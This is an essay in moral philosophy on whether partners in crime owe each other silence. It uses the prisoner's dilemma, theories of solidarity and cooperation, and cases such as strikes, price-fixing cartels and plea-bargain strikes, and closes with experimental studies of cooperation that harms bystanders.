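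Families are a hard case for Simmons, since it is difficult to say what general principle requires someone to visit his own mother in hospital but not the woman in the next bed. Horton has difficulty with the gang instead. He can point out that families and political communities provide goods that people can hardly live without, such as care and order, and that a gang doesn't provide these to the public, but he is then judging the practice by what it does.

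If the two robbers really are brothers, both sides can be partly right. One brother may owe the other prison visits, help with a lawyer and childcare during his sentence. He would owe the same kind of help even if they had never robbed anyone. None of it requires him to hide the robbery, and he can do most of it after confessing.

Samuel Scheffler's "distributive objection" goes further, since it also applies to the duties of ordinary friends. Suppose Ann can help only one of two people, Bob and Carl, who need help equally. If she tosses a coin, each has an even chance. But if she and Bob become friends, Bob gets both the pleasure of her friendship and the first claim on her help, while Carl loses his chance of help because of a friendship between two other people. Scheffler calls such duties "moral tax shelters", a phrase quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

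The encyclopedia gives three defenses of solidarity. First, people who stand together against oppression are often the worst off, so their duties to one another don't protect the better off. Second, special duties can benefit everyone, as when a lawyer's duty to her client protects innocent defendants. Third, justice limits what members may do for each other. Two guilty robbers can't use the first two defenses, and the third counts against them.

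The householder's complaint is stronger than Carl's. Ann hasn't harmed Carl or taken anything from him, and most people think she may put her friend first. So one can reject the distributive objection and still deny that robbers have a duty to cover for each other. Scheffler himself thought that people have special responsibilities when they have good reason to value a relationship for its own sake, which brothers usually do and partners in a robbery usually don't.

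### Respecting what a gang cares about

The partner could also appeal to Laura Valentini's theory of social norms, according to which people should often follow a norm simply because others care about it. Klosko (2024), in *Political Obligations and Respect for Social Norms*, discusses her example of Abel, who takes off his shoes in a Hindu temple although the worshippers' reasons for the rule don't persuade him. The practice is central to how they see themselves, and by following it he respects them as agents. Silence may be just as central to how a robber sees himself, as Cohen's Mafioso would certainly say it is.

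But Valentini adds two conditions. The commitment must be morally permissible, and respecting it must not be too burdensome. A norm of hiding serious crimes fails the first condition. It may also fail the second, since a prisoner who stays silent while his partner confesses gets a payoff of minus 3 when he could have had 1.

Valentini accepts that on her theory the obligation to obey the law is rather weak, and no different in kind from the obligation to queue for a bus. Assault is seriously wrong mostly because of what it does to the victim. Klosko thinks that reasons of this sort explain so much of what we owe that respect for the norm adds little. Something similar may be true of informing. When a robber's betrayal of his partner seems shabby, the reason may be that he lied to his partner, used his trust to get a lighter sentence, or exaggerated his partner's part in the crime to please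 the prosecutor. It would be wrong to treat anybody like that, so we don't need a special norm among thieves to explain why it is wrong.

### Is loyalty worth anything in a bad cause?

A robber who owes his partner nothing might still deserve some admiration for standing by him. People admire many things that nobody has a right to demand. So even if the partner has no claim to loyalty, we can still ask whether the robber's loyalty is good.

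Forst (2021), in *Solidarity*, compares solidarity to courage. It is a virtue in the sense that it takes people beyond narrow self-interest, but it is morally neutral, because a Mafia family depends on it as much as any good cause does. Its worth has to come from other principles, such as justice. One can avoid this conclusion by denying that mafiosi have solidarity at all. Sally Scholz, who studies political movements, reserves the term "political solidarity" for groups that oppose injustice, and holds that members of a white supremacist group can't be in solidarity because they have no duty to help each other do wrong. Tava (2021), in *Justice, emotions, and solidarity*, describes how the philosopher Jürgen Habermas once made solidarity the "reverse side" of justice, to distinguish it from the followership of Nazi Germany. But using another word for what holds a wrongful group together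 doesn't make outsiders any safer from it.

The philosopher Andrea Sangiovanni uses the word more widely. On his account, people are in solidarity when they identify with each other and act together to overcome some serious adversity. Each must be committed to sharing the others' fate and to not bypassing their will, and each must trust the others to do the same. A prison sentence is certainly adversity, so two robbers who keep silent can meet every condition. Sangiovanni thinks that overcoming adversity together can be valuable in itself, beyond its results, but only if what people achieve is worthwhile. Escaping a just conviction isn't. (Escaping an unjust one may be, but solidarity against unjust institutions raises questions of its own.)

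This allows a more careful view than Forst's. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the Mafia example shows only that solidarity isn't always good. It might still be an essential part of something good in the right circumstances. For example, if striking workers lose, we may admire their stand even though it achieved nothing, and if they win, their victory seems better than if the employer had just had a change of heart.

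Avery Kolers takes solidarity to mean deferring to others about what to do, typically to people who suffer injustice. He thinks it has value within the group even if it fails to change anything, because those who act together on these terms already relate to one another fairly. Two robbers who treat each other as equals have perhaps achieved some of this fairness, but Kolers has in mind people who live by the norms they hope to spread, and robbers can't want everyone to treat property as they do.

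Immanuel Kant's remark about a scoundrel suggests that loyalty among wrongdoers may even make matters worse. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he argues that nothing is good without qualification except a good will. Moderation and self-control seem good, but he says a scoundrel's coolness makes him both more dangerous and more abominable in our eyes. Loyalty clearly makes robbers more dangerous, as Augustine had already said. It is less clear that loyalty makes them more abominable. Most people would think worse of a robber who sold out his partner for a month off his sentence than of one who refused, even though victims are better off with the disloyal robber.

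The difference may be that coolness involves no concern for anyone. A loyal robber cares what happens to another person and will give something up for him. That is good even in a robber, but he can be loyal without hiding what they did.

Philosophers are similarly divided about loyalty. In *The Limits of Loyalty* (2007), Simon Keller doubts that loyalty as such is a virtue. He treats loyalty to a friend, a parent and a country as different attitudes, each of which we have to assess on its merits. John Kleinig thinks loyalty is a virtue like conscientiousness or courage, which help people carry out their other commitments, including bad ones. He also denies that loyal people must go along with whatever the person or group they are loyal to wants. A loyal citizen can oppose her government, and by the same reasoning a loyal friend might try hard to persuade a robber to give himself up.

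One kind of loyalty seems admirable although it helps nobody. In *Solidarity, Self-Deprivation, and Selflessness*, on the Blog of the APA, Rowan Mellor imagines a prisoner of war whose captors offer him early release because his father is a senior officer. He refuses, though he knows that refusing won't free any of the others. Mellor suggests that the prisoner is thinking only about whether "we" go free, so he doesn't consider his own release separately. This is a kind of selflessness, and it guards against the common habit of exaggerating one's own importance.

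A robber who turns down the prosecutor's offer may be thinking in the same way, and on Mellor's account he would deserve some of the same credit. But the prisoner of war disregards only his own interests, while the robber also disregards the householder's. He could avoid this by confessing and refusing the reward, so that he told the truth about the robbery and still went to prison with his partner. This would leave him worse off than either silence or an ordinary confession, and few robbers are likely to do it, but it shows that he can share his partner's burdens without concealing the crime.

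### What about a warning?

A robber who has decided to confess might at least warn his partner. In the original story the prisoners can't talk to each other, but suppose one can send a message through a lawyer while his partner can still change his plea. If he confesses without warning, he gets 4 and his silent partner gets minus 3. If he sends a warning, his partner will confess too and each gets 1. The warning leaves the first man 3 worse off and the second 4 better off. The public loses nothing, and both robbers now go to prison.

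In *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, Gilbert (2022) holds that people who are doing something together need the others' concurrence to leave early, so warning a partner that you are leaving doesn't release you from the agreement. But she also claims that neither party is bound after the other breaks an agreement. As soon as one man confesses, his partner is free to confess too, and a warning would let him know this. Without one, he may stay silent out of loyalty to an agreement that no longer exists.

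A simpler reason to warn him doesn't depend on whether the agreement is valid. Gilbert imagines that Adam tricks Eve into believing they have an agreement, and Eve loses something by relying on it. Gilbert says Adam is morally responsible for the damage, whether or not he has any obligation under the agreement. T. M. Scanlon defends a similar principle in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). If you have led someone to expect that you will do something, and he will suffer a significant loss by relying on you, you must take reasonable steps to prevent that loss, and a timely warning is often enough.

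So a prisoner who assured his partner that he wouldn't talk seems to owe him a warning before talking, even if he never owed him silence. He may object that he would lose 3 by giving one. But he would gain that 3 only because his partner still trusted him, so asking him to give it up is hardly unfair. On Shiffrin's account, robbers could also validly promise to warn each other, provided the warning does outsiders no harm. And a norm of giving warnings could pass Valentini's test of permissibility, which a norm of silence fails.

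The partner can complain only that the other man shouldn't have let him get a longer sentence than necessary, not that he was entitled to count on help with a cover-up. Even this complaint would be much weaker if he had received no assurance and the two had simply hoped for the best.

Whether a robber should warn his accomplice before confessing also depends on what the accomplice would do with the warning. An accomplice in a cell can only confess or stay silent, but one still at home might burn the evidence, leave the country or frighten a witness, which would harm people who had no part in the arrangement. A robber who expects that should go to the police before warning him. The robber can still tell the truth about how much of the robbery was his own idea.

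## How can harmful cooperation be told from justified solidarity?

A robber may owe his partner nothing more than a warning, but some groups are right to stand together against a prosecutor, an employer or a government. Their members may feel just as loyal as robbers do, and gain just as much from cooperating, so neither loyalty nor gain shows whether a group's solidarity is justified. A better test considers everyone the group affects. Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, asks which joint plan would have the best results for all of them. T. M. Scanlon asks whether any of them could reasonably object to the principle the group is acting on.

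### Joining whoever is ready to help everyone

Regan wanted to repair act-utilitarianism, the theory that each person should do whatever has the best results given what everyone else is doing. He imagines two people, Whiff and Poof, who each have a button. The results are worth 10 to the world as a whole if both push, 6 if neither does, and 0 if only one does. Suppose neither pushes. Whiff has done the best he can given Poof's choice, because pushing alone would cut the total from 6 to 0, and the same is true of Poof. Both have obeyed the theory, even though they could have produced 10 by pushing together.

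Regan calls his remedy co-operative utilitarianism. It gives each person five things to do:

1. Be ready to do your part in whatever joint plan has the best results for everyone.
2. Find out who else is ready and understands the situation.
3. Predict what all the other people will do.
4. Work out the best plan for those who are ready, given what the others will do.
5. Do your part in it.

The second step looks circular because, to count as ready, Whiff must have identified Poof correctly, and Poof must have identified Whiff correctly. Regan answers with a process of elimination. Each person starts by treating everybody as a possible partner, removes anyone who makes a mistake or drops out, works out the best plan for those who remain, and checks again until there is nobody left to remove. They don't need to talk to each other, so in principle two prisoners in separate cells could do it.

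Being loyal to a partner doesn't make someone ready in this sense. In one of Regan's examples, Poof is selfish and pushes only because he has misunderstood what is good for him. He does the right thing but doesn't cooperate with Whiff, because he isn't trying to produce the best results. A robber who keeps silent for his partner's sake is trying to get a short sentence for two people rather than the best results, so he belongs in the third step, among those whose behaviour one can only predict.

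Suppose one robber has come to care about everybody equally, and the public loses 10 if both men stay silent. Mutual silence then has the lowest total, so he should confess even if he expects his partner to stay silent out of loyalty. If his partner has also come to care about everybody equally, the best plan is for both to confess.

Regan's procedure differs from act-utilitarianism when the public's loss is smaller, say 4.5. Mutual silence is then worth 1.5 in total, a lone confession 1 and two confessions 2. A well-meaning robber who takes his partner's silence as given will stay silent, since 1.5 is more than 1. His equally well-meaning partner will reason the same way, so like Whiff and Poof they will miss the best outcome. Regan's procedure gets them both to confess. Hayward (2023), in *Doing Our “Best”?*, argues similarly that moral agents shouldn't just react to the world as it is,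 because their own moral reasons partly shape it. If they frame their options collectively, they can reach better outcomes than strict act-utilitarians would.

Regan also doesn't ask people to make useless sacrifices. He imagines a lawn that 1,000 people could cross but that can survive only about 100 crossings. If 500 selfish people will cross anyway, which is enough to ruin the grass, the 500 considerate people may as well cross too. This seems right about lawns, but it is more worrying when nineteen police officers have signed a false report and the twentieth knows that his refusal would change nothing. If only results matter, he may sign. Most people would say he shouldn't add his name to a lie about someone the police have beaten, even if the lie will succeed without him.

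### When outsiders want a dilemma left unsolved

Writers on the prisoner's dilemma usually look for ways to solve it. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) uses "everyone" in the phrase worse for everyone to mean all the people in some group. Most of his examples involve large groups with no obvious victims outside them, such as fishermen who overfish the same sea or commuters who would all travel faster if they took the bus. He describes four changes of character that could solve any such dilemma. People might become trustworthy, so that they keep an agreement to cooperate; become reluctant to benefit from other people's efforts without contributing; become Kantians, who do only what they could rationally will everyone to do; or come to care enough about others.

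All four changes lead fishermen to the same result, but they lead robbers to different ones. Trustworthy robbers will keep an agreement to stay silent, and a robber who hates to take advantage of his partner's silence will also stay silent. But a robber who cares equally about everyone will confess if the public has enough to lose. What a Kantian robber does depends on whether he asks what would happen if both prisoners confessed or what would happen if all criminals hid their crimes.

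In *The Emergence of Norms* (1977), the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit argued that many social norms exist because they get people out of dilemmas of this kind. According to The New Rambler's *Where Do Norms Come From?*, she thought that people could not easily reach the better outcome without "a norm, backed by appropriate sanctions". Typical examples are paying one's taxes and keeping off a neighbour's lawn. A gang's rule against informing, enforced by beatings, works in the same way. The gang's neighbours would like this rule to collapse, though, whereas taxpayers' neighbours want the tax norm to hold.

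A group shouldn't always leave its dilemma unsolved just because outsiders want it to. Parfit also describes what he calls the Dilemma of the Oppressed, in which a ruling group opposes the solution. Each subject of a dictator may be safer at home than at a demonstration, though all would be better off if they all went. The dictator is an outsider to their cooperation and stands to lose by it, just as the householder loses by the robbers' silence. So we need to know whether outsiders have a good objection to the cooperation, as well as whether they would lose by it.

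### Who could reasonably object?

In *What We Owe to Each Other*, Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if every principle that would allow it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. To apply this test, we consider how a principle would affect people in each position and compare their objections one person at a time. We don't add up small objections from many people to outweigh a serious objection from one.

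A principle might let people hide a serious crime together whenever doing so would shorten their sentences. The householder can object that she would never get her savings back and that the robbers could come again. The robber can object to the opposite principle, which would require him to confess, because he would go to prison. His objection might be stronger if we compared only the size of the two losses, since two years in prison may well be worse than losing one's savings. But Scanlon thinks it matters whether people had a fair chance to avoid a burden by choosing differently. The robber could have avoided prison by not robbing anyone, while the householder had no such chance to avoid her loss.

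The test also handles the case of the twentieth police officer better. The man the police beat can object to any principle that lets each officer lie because the others are already lying, since that principle would excuse all twenty.

Price-fixing is a harder case. A cartel may take only a little from each of a million customers, while its owners would lose a great deal if they had to compete. Comparing individual objections one at a time therefore seems to favour the owners. The best reply is that a principle applies generally. If it permits soft-drink firms to fix prices, it also permits bakers, landlords and phone companies to do so, and the same customer has to pay all of them.

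Critics often complain that the test depends entirely on what counts as "reasonable." If we already believe that the householder has been wronged, we will find her objection reasonable, and the test will only confirm what we thought before. This criticism has some merit. Gauthier's proviso had the same problem, since it needed some prior idea of what outsiders are entitled to. But Scanlon, unlike Gauthier, isn't trying to derive morality from non-moral premises. His test is still useful because, to apply it, the group must identify the people it would harm and find a justification it could offer to each of them.

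### The same silence in different settings

The tests are easiest to compare on groups that act in similar ways. Each group below refuses something that someone else wants from it, and in each a member might do better by breaking ranks.

| Group | Who bears the cost | What claim they have | Is the institution just? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty robbers who stay silent | The victims, and anyone the robbers rob next | To get their money back and to be safe | Yes, if trials are fair and sentences proportionate |
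| Innocent suspects who won't plead guilty | The prosecutor, who loses a quick conviction, and taxpayers, who fund a trial | None to a false confession | Perhaps in general, but not in pressing these men to confess |
| Firms that fix prices | Customers | To a price that sellers haven't rigged | Competition law is, for the most part |
| Workers on strike | The employer, and customers who go without | The employer has none to workers who bargain singly; customers may have one to essential services | It depends how much power the employer has over wages |
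| Villagers who hide refugees from a persecuting regime | Officials, and neighbours who may suffer reprisals | Officials have none to obedience; neighbours have one not to be endangered carelessly | No |

Innocent suspects are a good comparison with robbers because both pairs can have the same scores. If two innocent suspects stay silent, the public loses nothing by their release and may even gain, since the police have a reason to keep looking for the real robber. By Regan's test, silence is the best plan for two innocent men who can rely on each other, with a total score of 6.

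Regan's test gives a less comforting result when one innocent prisoner is sure that the other will confess. By the prisoners' scores, the total is 1 if he stays silent and 2 if he confesses too, so it seems he should confess to a robbery he didn't commit. Regan deliberately leaves open which results are good, so one could avoid this conclusion by counting a false conviction as very bad in itself. Scanlon's test avoids it more directly, because nobody could reasonably insist on a principle that requires an innocent man to confess for the sake of a higher total.

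The villagers have a real counterpart in the people of Le Chambon-sur-Lignon and the surrounding plateau in southern France, who sheltered thousands of refugees, many of them Jews, during the Second World War. Like robbers, they depended on one another not to talk. The officials who came looking for the refugees had no good objection to this silence, because they wanted to deport innocent people.

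Resistance can nevertheless harm people who do have good reason to object. After Czechoslovak agents fatally wounded the Nazi official Reinhard Heydrich in 1942, the Germans destroyed the village of Lidice and shot its men. The Germans were to blame for the massacre. But even in a just cause, anyone planning such an attack has to consider what may happen to people who never agreed to the risk.

### Why may workers do what firms may not?

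Strikers and cartels both raise a price by withholding supply together, and American courts once treated them alike. In 1908 the Supreme Court ruled that a hatters' union had broken the Sherman Act, the main law against monopolies, by organising a boycott of a manufacturer. Congress responded in 1914 with the Clayton Act, which declared that human labour is not "a commodity or article of commerce". That declaration alone does little to separate strikes from cartels morally, since an employer who pays more for labour loses money just as a customer who pays more for hats does.

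A better reason is that a strike may correct an imbalance, while a cartel creates one. Suppose the only mine in a valley earns 10 from each hour a miner works. Competing mines would bid the wage up towards 10, but with nowhere else to go, each miner has to accept 6. If the miners strike together and get 9, the company loses 3 for each hour worked, which is only part of what it gained by bargaining with them one at a time. By contrast, firms that agree to charge 3 for a drink that would otherwise cost 2 move the price away from the competitive level.

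This reason has limits. If the valley already had ten mines paying close to 10, a union that forced the wage to 12 would be harder to distinguish from a cartel. The raise would have to come at the expense of the mines' customers, or of people who would have found work at 10 and now can't.

Striking workers also differ from price-fixing firms in that they withhold their own labour. A law that makes firms set their prices separately leaves them free to run their businesses, but a law that makes people go to work when they have all decided to stop comes much closer to forced labour. That is a serious objection to banning strikes, even when the workers' demands are excessive.

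Some outsiders have strong claims against strikers too. A patient in intensive care can reasonably reject a principle that allows every nurse to leave at once. Since 1990, Italian law has required strikers in essential services such as hospitals to keep a minimum service running, which protects the patient without taking away the nurses' right to strike.

Unions have also used solidarity against other workers. In the early 1940s, the Brotherhood of Locomotive Firemen represented all the firemen on several railways in the American South but didn't admit Black members. It negotiated an agreement designed to drive Black firemen out of their jobs. In *Steele v. Louisville & Nashville Railroad* (1944), the Supreme Court held that a union with the sole right to bargain for a group of workers must represent all of them fairly. The white firemen showed solidarity and used the same bargaining power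 that justified unions elsewhere, but they used it to harm their Black colleagues, who had strong grounds to object.

### Does the right to silence cancel a duty to confess?

The law protects a robber's silence even though his victims have a good objection to it. Under the Fifth Amendment, nobody in the United States may be compelled to be a witness against himself in a criminal case. Without this right, a suspect questioned under oath might have to choose between convicting himself, committing perjury and going to jail for refusing to answer. The police would also have more reason to pressure suspects, some of whom would be innocent.

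Householders can accept all of this. Because they might be suspects themselves one day, they have good reason to reject a principle that lets officials force people to talk. But their reasons concern what officials would do with that power. They don't apply when a guilty man decides for himself to tell the truth, so they don't cancel any duty he has to confess.

The right against self-incrimination is not meant to protect loyalty. American prosecutors can compel a witness to testify about someone else, even a partner he wants to protect, once they have guaranteed not to use his words against him.

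A duty to confess weakens when the punishment is far too severe. In eighteenth-century England, stealing goods worth 40 shillings from a house was a hanging offence, and juries often avoided a death sentence by finding that the goods were worth 39. The jurist William Blackstone called this "pious perjury". If honest jurors would lie to save a thief from hanging, we can hardly expect the thief to confess. He could reasonably reject a principle that required him to, even though he could have avoided the danger by not stealing. He would still owe the householder the goods he stole.

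### What if defendants refused to plead guilty?

The severity of punishment is also central to a modern proposal for solidarity among people accused of crimes. Most American defendants accept a plea bargain instead of going to trial, pleading guilty in return for a lighter sentence or a lesser charge. Susan Burton, an organiser who had been in prison, asked the lawyer and writer Michelle Alexander what would happen if thousands of defendants refused. Alexander concluded in a 2012 New York Times essay that the courts could not cope.

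*No Justice, No Pleas* (Crespo, 2022) develops the idea into a plan for unions of defendants. According to the Supreme Court, 97 per cent of federal convictions and 94 per cent of state convictions come from guilty pleas. Trial rates of 1 to 5 per cent are common, and many courts can't manage more. Crespo estimates that persuading 5 per cent of the defendants who don't now go to trial to insist on one would double the demand on the system. He also quotes a chief prosecutor whose office files about 7,000 felony cases a year and holds 400 to 500 trials. There, taking 5 per cent of the remaining cases to trial would add about 325 trials, an increase of roughly 65 to 80 per cent. That is less than double, but still more than an office already at capacity could absorb.

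It is puzzling that so many defendants plead guilty if so few could halt the courts by refusing. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2010), in *The Prisoners’ (Plea Bargain) Dilemma*, compare defendants to a battalion of unarmed soldiers facing one man with a single bullet. If they all charged, they would overpower him and lose at most one soldier. But if he threatens to shoot the first soldier who moves, none of them will move.

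A prosecutor can do the same with a list of priorities. Suppose she has 100 defendants and enough money for five trials. Anyone she tries will get ten years, and anyone who pleads guilty will get four. If all of them refuse to plead, five go to prison for ten years and she has to drop the other 95 cases. Before anyone knows whom she will choose, each defendant's expected sentence is half a year. But if she announces the first five names, each of those five will prefer four years to ten and plead guilty. She still has the money for five trials, so she names five more, and eventually all 100 accept four years.

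The first five are in a worse position than our robbers, who both gain if both keep silent. If all 100 defendants refuse to plead, the first five get ten years each instead of the four they could have had by pleading. They gain nothing from the strike's success, so the other 95 would have to compensate them somehow.

Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar doubt that defendants could organize a collective refusal to accept pleas. Most don't know each other, and communication among large numbers of them would be hard. No court would enforce such an agreement, and gangs can't easily punish someone for a plea they never hear about. Public defenders, whom the state pays to represent poor defendants, know many of the people involved, but each has a duty to the individual client. A lawyer who advised the first client on the list to refuse a good offer would be sacrificing that client for the rest.

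Crespo recounts a story collected by the law professor Albert Alschuler about a defence lawyer who saw a judge sentence one client harshly and at once demanded jury trials for all the others. Nothing in the story suggests that the lawyer consulted them. Crespo agrees that this was wrong and wants defendants and community organisers to lead any strike, with lawyers in support.

Organisers are also the main reason he is more hopeful. Arrests are heavily concentrated in particular neighbourhoods, so organisers can recruit people and win their trust before the police arrest them. Defendants plead guilty in open court, where others can see who has broken ranks. A union could support the families of members who go to prison, which would be one way of repaying the first five.

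Crespo's best evidence is the case of 230 people arrested during protests at Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. The courts in Washington had held only 226 jury trials in the previous year. More than half of the defendants signed an agreement to stand together in demanding trials. Twenty pleaded guilty, and the prosecutors failed to convict any of the others. This refutes the claim that such strikes are bound to fail, but it doesn't show that they would work for people accused of burglary or selling drugs. The protesters already shared a cause, and the prosecutors damaged their own case by withholding evidence.

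Even a strike that works may not be justified. If prosecutors have to drop cases, some guilty people will go free, and their victims have the same objection as our householder. Crespo mentions the suggestion that a strike might begin with minor offences, which would answer much of the objection because such offences usually have no victim. A strike among people accused of violent crimes would be much harder to defend to those they had hurt.

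The strikers do have one advantage over the robbers, which is that they aren't hiding anything. They ask the state to prove its case before a jury, as the Constitution requires. If the evidence is good and the prosecutor has the resources for a trial, the guilty will still go to prison.

The fairness of plea bargaining also matters. Even Friedman, in *In Defense of Plea Bargaining*, grants that in practice it probably doesn't make courts better at punishing the guilty and sparing the innocent, and may make them worse. Some versions are very hard to defend. *Resisting Mass Immigrant Prosecutions* describes a federal programme in which up to 100 people accused of entering the country illegally would speak briefly to a lawyer, plead guilty together and be sentenced in a single court appearance. When the government brought the programme to California in 2018, defendants and their lawyers refused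 to go along with immediate guilty pleas.

American prosecutors bring cases in the name of "the People". An essay in the magazine Hammer & Hope objects that this makes the accused, and anyone who gathers to support them, seem to be outside the public. An impartial test of solidarity has to count their interests too. A defendant's children can lose a parent for years, so they can object to needlessly long sentences as reasonably as victims can object to dropped charges.

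Nobody can be sure that the strikers would eventually gain. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar point out that prosecutors' budgets are small partly because plea bargaining exists. If plea bargaining stopped working, legislators might pay for more trials or make trials cheaper. Crespo replies that even a modest strike would require an enormous increase in spending. Whichever view is right, the first five defendants would risk six extra years in prison on a prediction about politics. They could reasonably reject any principle that required this of them. If they understand the risk and volunteer, they deserve admiration, and the organisers owe them an honest account of the odds.

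### Do impartial tests leave room for loyalty?

Neither test gives a partner's interests extra weight just because he is a partner. A mother who applied Regan's procedure strictly to every choice would have to give her child's place on a school trip to a stranger who would enjoy it slightly more. A utilitarian can reply that parents usually do the most good by looking after their own children, whom they know best. This is probably true, but it makes loyalty depend on a calculation whose result could change.

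Loyal people have their own reasons to accept some limits on their loyalty. Parfit observes that dilemmas arise among people who care about their families as well as among selfish people. Suppose each of two parents can give either a benefit of 3 to their own child or a benefit of 5 to the other's. Each child gets 3 if both parents favour their own, but 5 if both help the other's. Parents who care only about their own children therefore have reason to want a rule that stops both of them from favouring their own.

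Scanlon's test allows more partiality, because almost everyone has strong reasons to want close relationships and could reject principles that made them impossible. German law shows where the line might fall. It lets close relatives of the accused refuse to testify and doesn't punish people for shielding a relative from prosecution, but it doesn't exempt partners in crime merely for being partners. A victim may resent a mother who won't testify against her son and still understand why the law doesn't force her to. It is much harder to explain to the victim why the son's accomplice should have the same privilege.

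The philosopher Bernard Williams made a deeper objection. He imagined a man who can save only one of two drowning people, one of whom is his wife. If the man first checks whether morality permits him to prefer her, Williams said, he has had "one thought too many". This seems true of someone standing on a riverbank. But people needn't apply a test for principles before every act, and the husband can jump in because she is his wife. A robber who has all night to consider a deal has time to reflect, and he should ask whether morality permits him to favor his partner.

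### When every group thinks its cause is just

Robbers may say that the rich stole their money in the first place, and firms that fix prices may say that they are saving jobs from ruinous competition. Each group would probably pass the tests if it applied them to itself. Regan's theory is objective, so a group that sincerely but wrongly believes it is producing the best results hasn't done what the theory requires, but this is little help to people who can't tell that they are wrong.

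Avery Kolers's view of solidarity as deference suggests relying on someone else's judgement. One reason to do so, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that privilege can distort how people see an injustice they don't suffer. This is good advice for someone who already knows which group is suffering injustice, but it can't settle a dispute between two groups that both claim to be suffering it.

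A group can at least ask whether it would accept the same conduct from others. The soft-drink firms buy sugar, and their managers would be outraged if the sugar producers fixed its price to save jobs. Striking miners, by contrast, can usually accept that the railway workers who carry their coal may strike too, even though that strike would cost the miners money.

A group can also ask whether its plan would still work if it were announced. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant argued that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its principle could succeed only in secret. Strikers publish their demands, and defendants who refuse to plead guilty say so in open court, but a cartel depends on its customers not finding out. The villagers of Le Chambon also needed secrecy, so it matters whom a group is hiding from. They were hiding refugees from the police who wanted to deport them, and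 could have explained themselves to the refugees without embarrassment, whereas a cartel has to hide its plan from the customers who pay its higher prices.

The most reliable check is to let someone outside the group decide whether its cooperation is justified. Defendants who demand a jury trial do this, and workers can do it by agreeing to independent arbitration. Robbers keep silent so that nobody can judge them. People resisting a regime like Vichy France can't use this check, because the courts are part of the regime. They have to rely on their own judgement of who would be harmed and why, and they may get it wrong.

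## Does harm to outsiders make people less willing to cooperate?

An impartial test of solidarity has little use if people ignore everyone outside their group. Economists and psychologists have studied this by having two people play a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation costs a third person money. A purely selfish player should defect whether or not there is a victim, and a player who considers only what is best for the pair should cooperate either way. So if people cooperate less when it harms a third person, some of them must care about that person or expect their partner to.

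### A bystander who pays

Zhurakhovska (2014), in *Impartial Decision Makers and other Third Parties in Moral and Social Dilemmas*, describes an experiment that she and the legal scholar Christoph Engel ran at the University of Bonn. Of the 258 participants, nearly all of them students, 188 chose whether to cooperate with an anonymous partner. If both cooperated, they earned €5 each. If both defected, they earned €2.45 each. If only one cooperated, the defector earned €10 and the cooperator earned nothing. The other 70 participants made no decisions. Each was assigned to one pair and lost money if at least one of the two players cooperated. The researchers didn't mention markets or prices, since players who recognised a cartel might have refused to cooperate because cartels are illegal.

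| Bystander's loss | Players who cooperated | Combined earnings of all three if both players cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| No bystander | 50% | €10.00 |
| €0.30 | 35% | €9.70 |
| €2.10 | 20% | €7.90 |
| €4.80 | 12.5% | €5.20 |

The difference between 50 and 35 per cent could easily be due to chance in a sample of this size, but the larger losses clearly reduced cooperation.

The last column helps to explain why. Two defectors earned €4.90 between them and the bystander lost nothing. Even with the largest loss, the three people had slightly more in total if the players cooperated. A player who thought of all three as a team and added up their payoffs therefore had no reason to defect, and neither did a player who thought only of the pair. Yet cooperation fell by three quarters, apparently because many players objected to gaining at the expense of someone who had no say. The householder has the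 same objection to the robbers' silence, and people can accept it without thinking of her as one of "us".

Many people are conditional cooperators, who cooperate if they expect their partner to. Players might therefore have defected only because they expected their partners to spare the bystander by defecting. To check this, the researchers paid players up to €2 for guessing how many others in their session had cooperated. Among players who made the same guess, the largest loss to the bystander still reduced cooperation by about 32 percentage points.

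The players then formed new groups and played a second version, in which the bystander lost money only if both players cooperated. This is closer to the robbers' situation, where one confession is enough to spare the public. In this version, even a loss of 30 cents clearly reduced cooperation, to 21 per cent, and only 4 per cent cooperated when the bystander stood to lose €4.80. However, having already played the first version may have influenced the players.

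In *Conditional cooperation with negative externalities*, Engel and Zhurakhovska (2014) also report that harm to outsiders reduces conditional cooperation. They attribute this to guilt, arguing that a dislike of inequality, a wish to return kindness or a concern for the total payoff can't explain their results. They think people feel most guilty when they profit from the harm they cause.

Engel and Zhurakhovska had earlier drawn the opposite conclusion. In the original title of their 2012 preprint, they called harm to an innocent outsider a "lubricant" of cooperation. The Max Planck Institute's discussion paper series now lists the preprint under the same number as *Conditional Cooperation With Negative Externalities*, the title of the later article. The Bonn sessions took place in February 2014, after the preprint appeared, so new data may explain the change of mind. The preprint is an early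 version of the same project, and counting it as a separate study with the opposite result would be a mistake.

### Why did another experiment find no change?

Van der Iest, Dijkstra and Stokman (2011), in *Not 'Just the two of us'*, concluded that harm to a third person didn't change how often people cooperated overall. They had 176 students at the University of South Carolina play a single dilemma for up to $5. Without a third person, 30 per cent cooperated. In one condition with a third person, who received $5 if both players defected and nothing if both cooperated, 18 per cent of players cooperated.

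With about 44 people in each condition, this apparent fall could be due to chance. On these figures, the true effect could be anything from a fall of 30 points to a rise of 6, so the experiment was too small to contradict the one in Bonn. Van der Iest and colleagues also had a condition in which the third person received $2 whatever the players did, and 39 per cent cooperated in it. The difference between 39 and 18 per cent is less likely to be due to chance, and it may be the fairer comparison because a third person was present in both cases.

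The kind of harm also differed. Bystanders in Bonn lost money they already had, while those in South Carolina missed a payment they might have received. Under Gauthier's proviso, making someone worse off is different from failing to benefit them, and perhaps the players saw it that way too.

In a second study, students in the Netherlands played for imaginary points and answered a questionnaire about how they would divide money. Harm to the third person again made no clear difference overall. But students who gave more competitive answers defected more when defecting benefited the third person. This result is fragile because the average student gave fewer than one competitive answer out of nine. Perhaps the third person gave competitive students an excuse to do what they already wanted to do, as a robber who confesses for a lighter sentence can say he did it for the victims.

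A larger experiment supports the Bonn result. In *Gender and Cooperation in the Presence of Negative Externalities*, Haucap, Heldman and Rau (2022) analysed data from 382 online participants, having published their predictions in advance. Players chose a "high price" or a "low price", and two who both chose the high price earned €14 each instead of €10. In one condition, this cost a third person €3 of their starting €6. When the high price harmed nobody, 52 per cent of players chose it, compared with 38 per cent when it harmed the third person.

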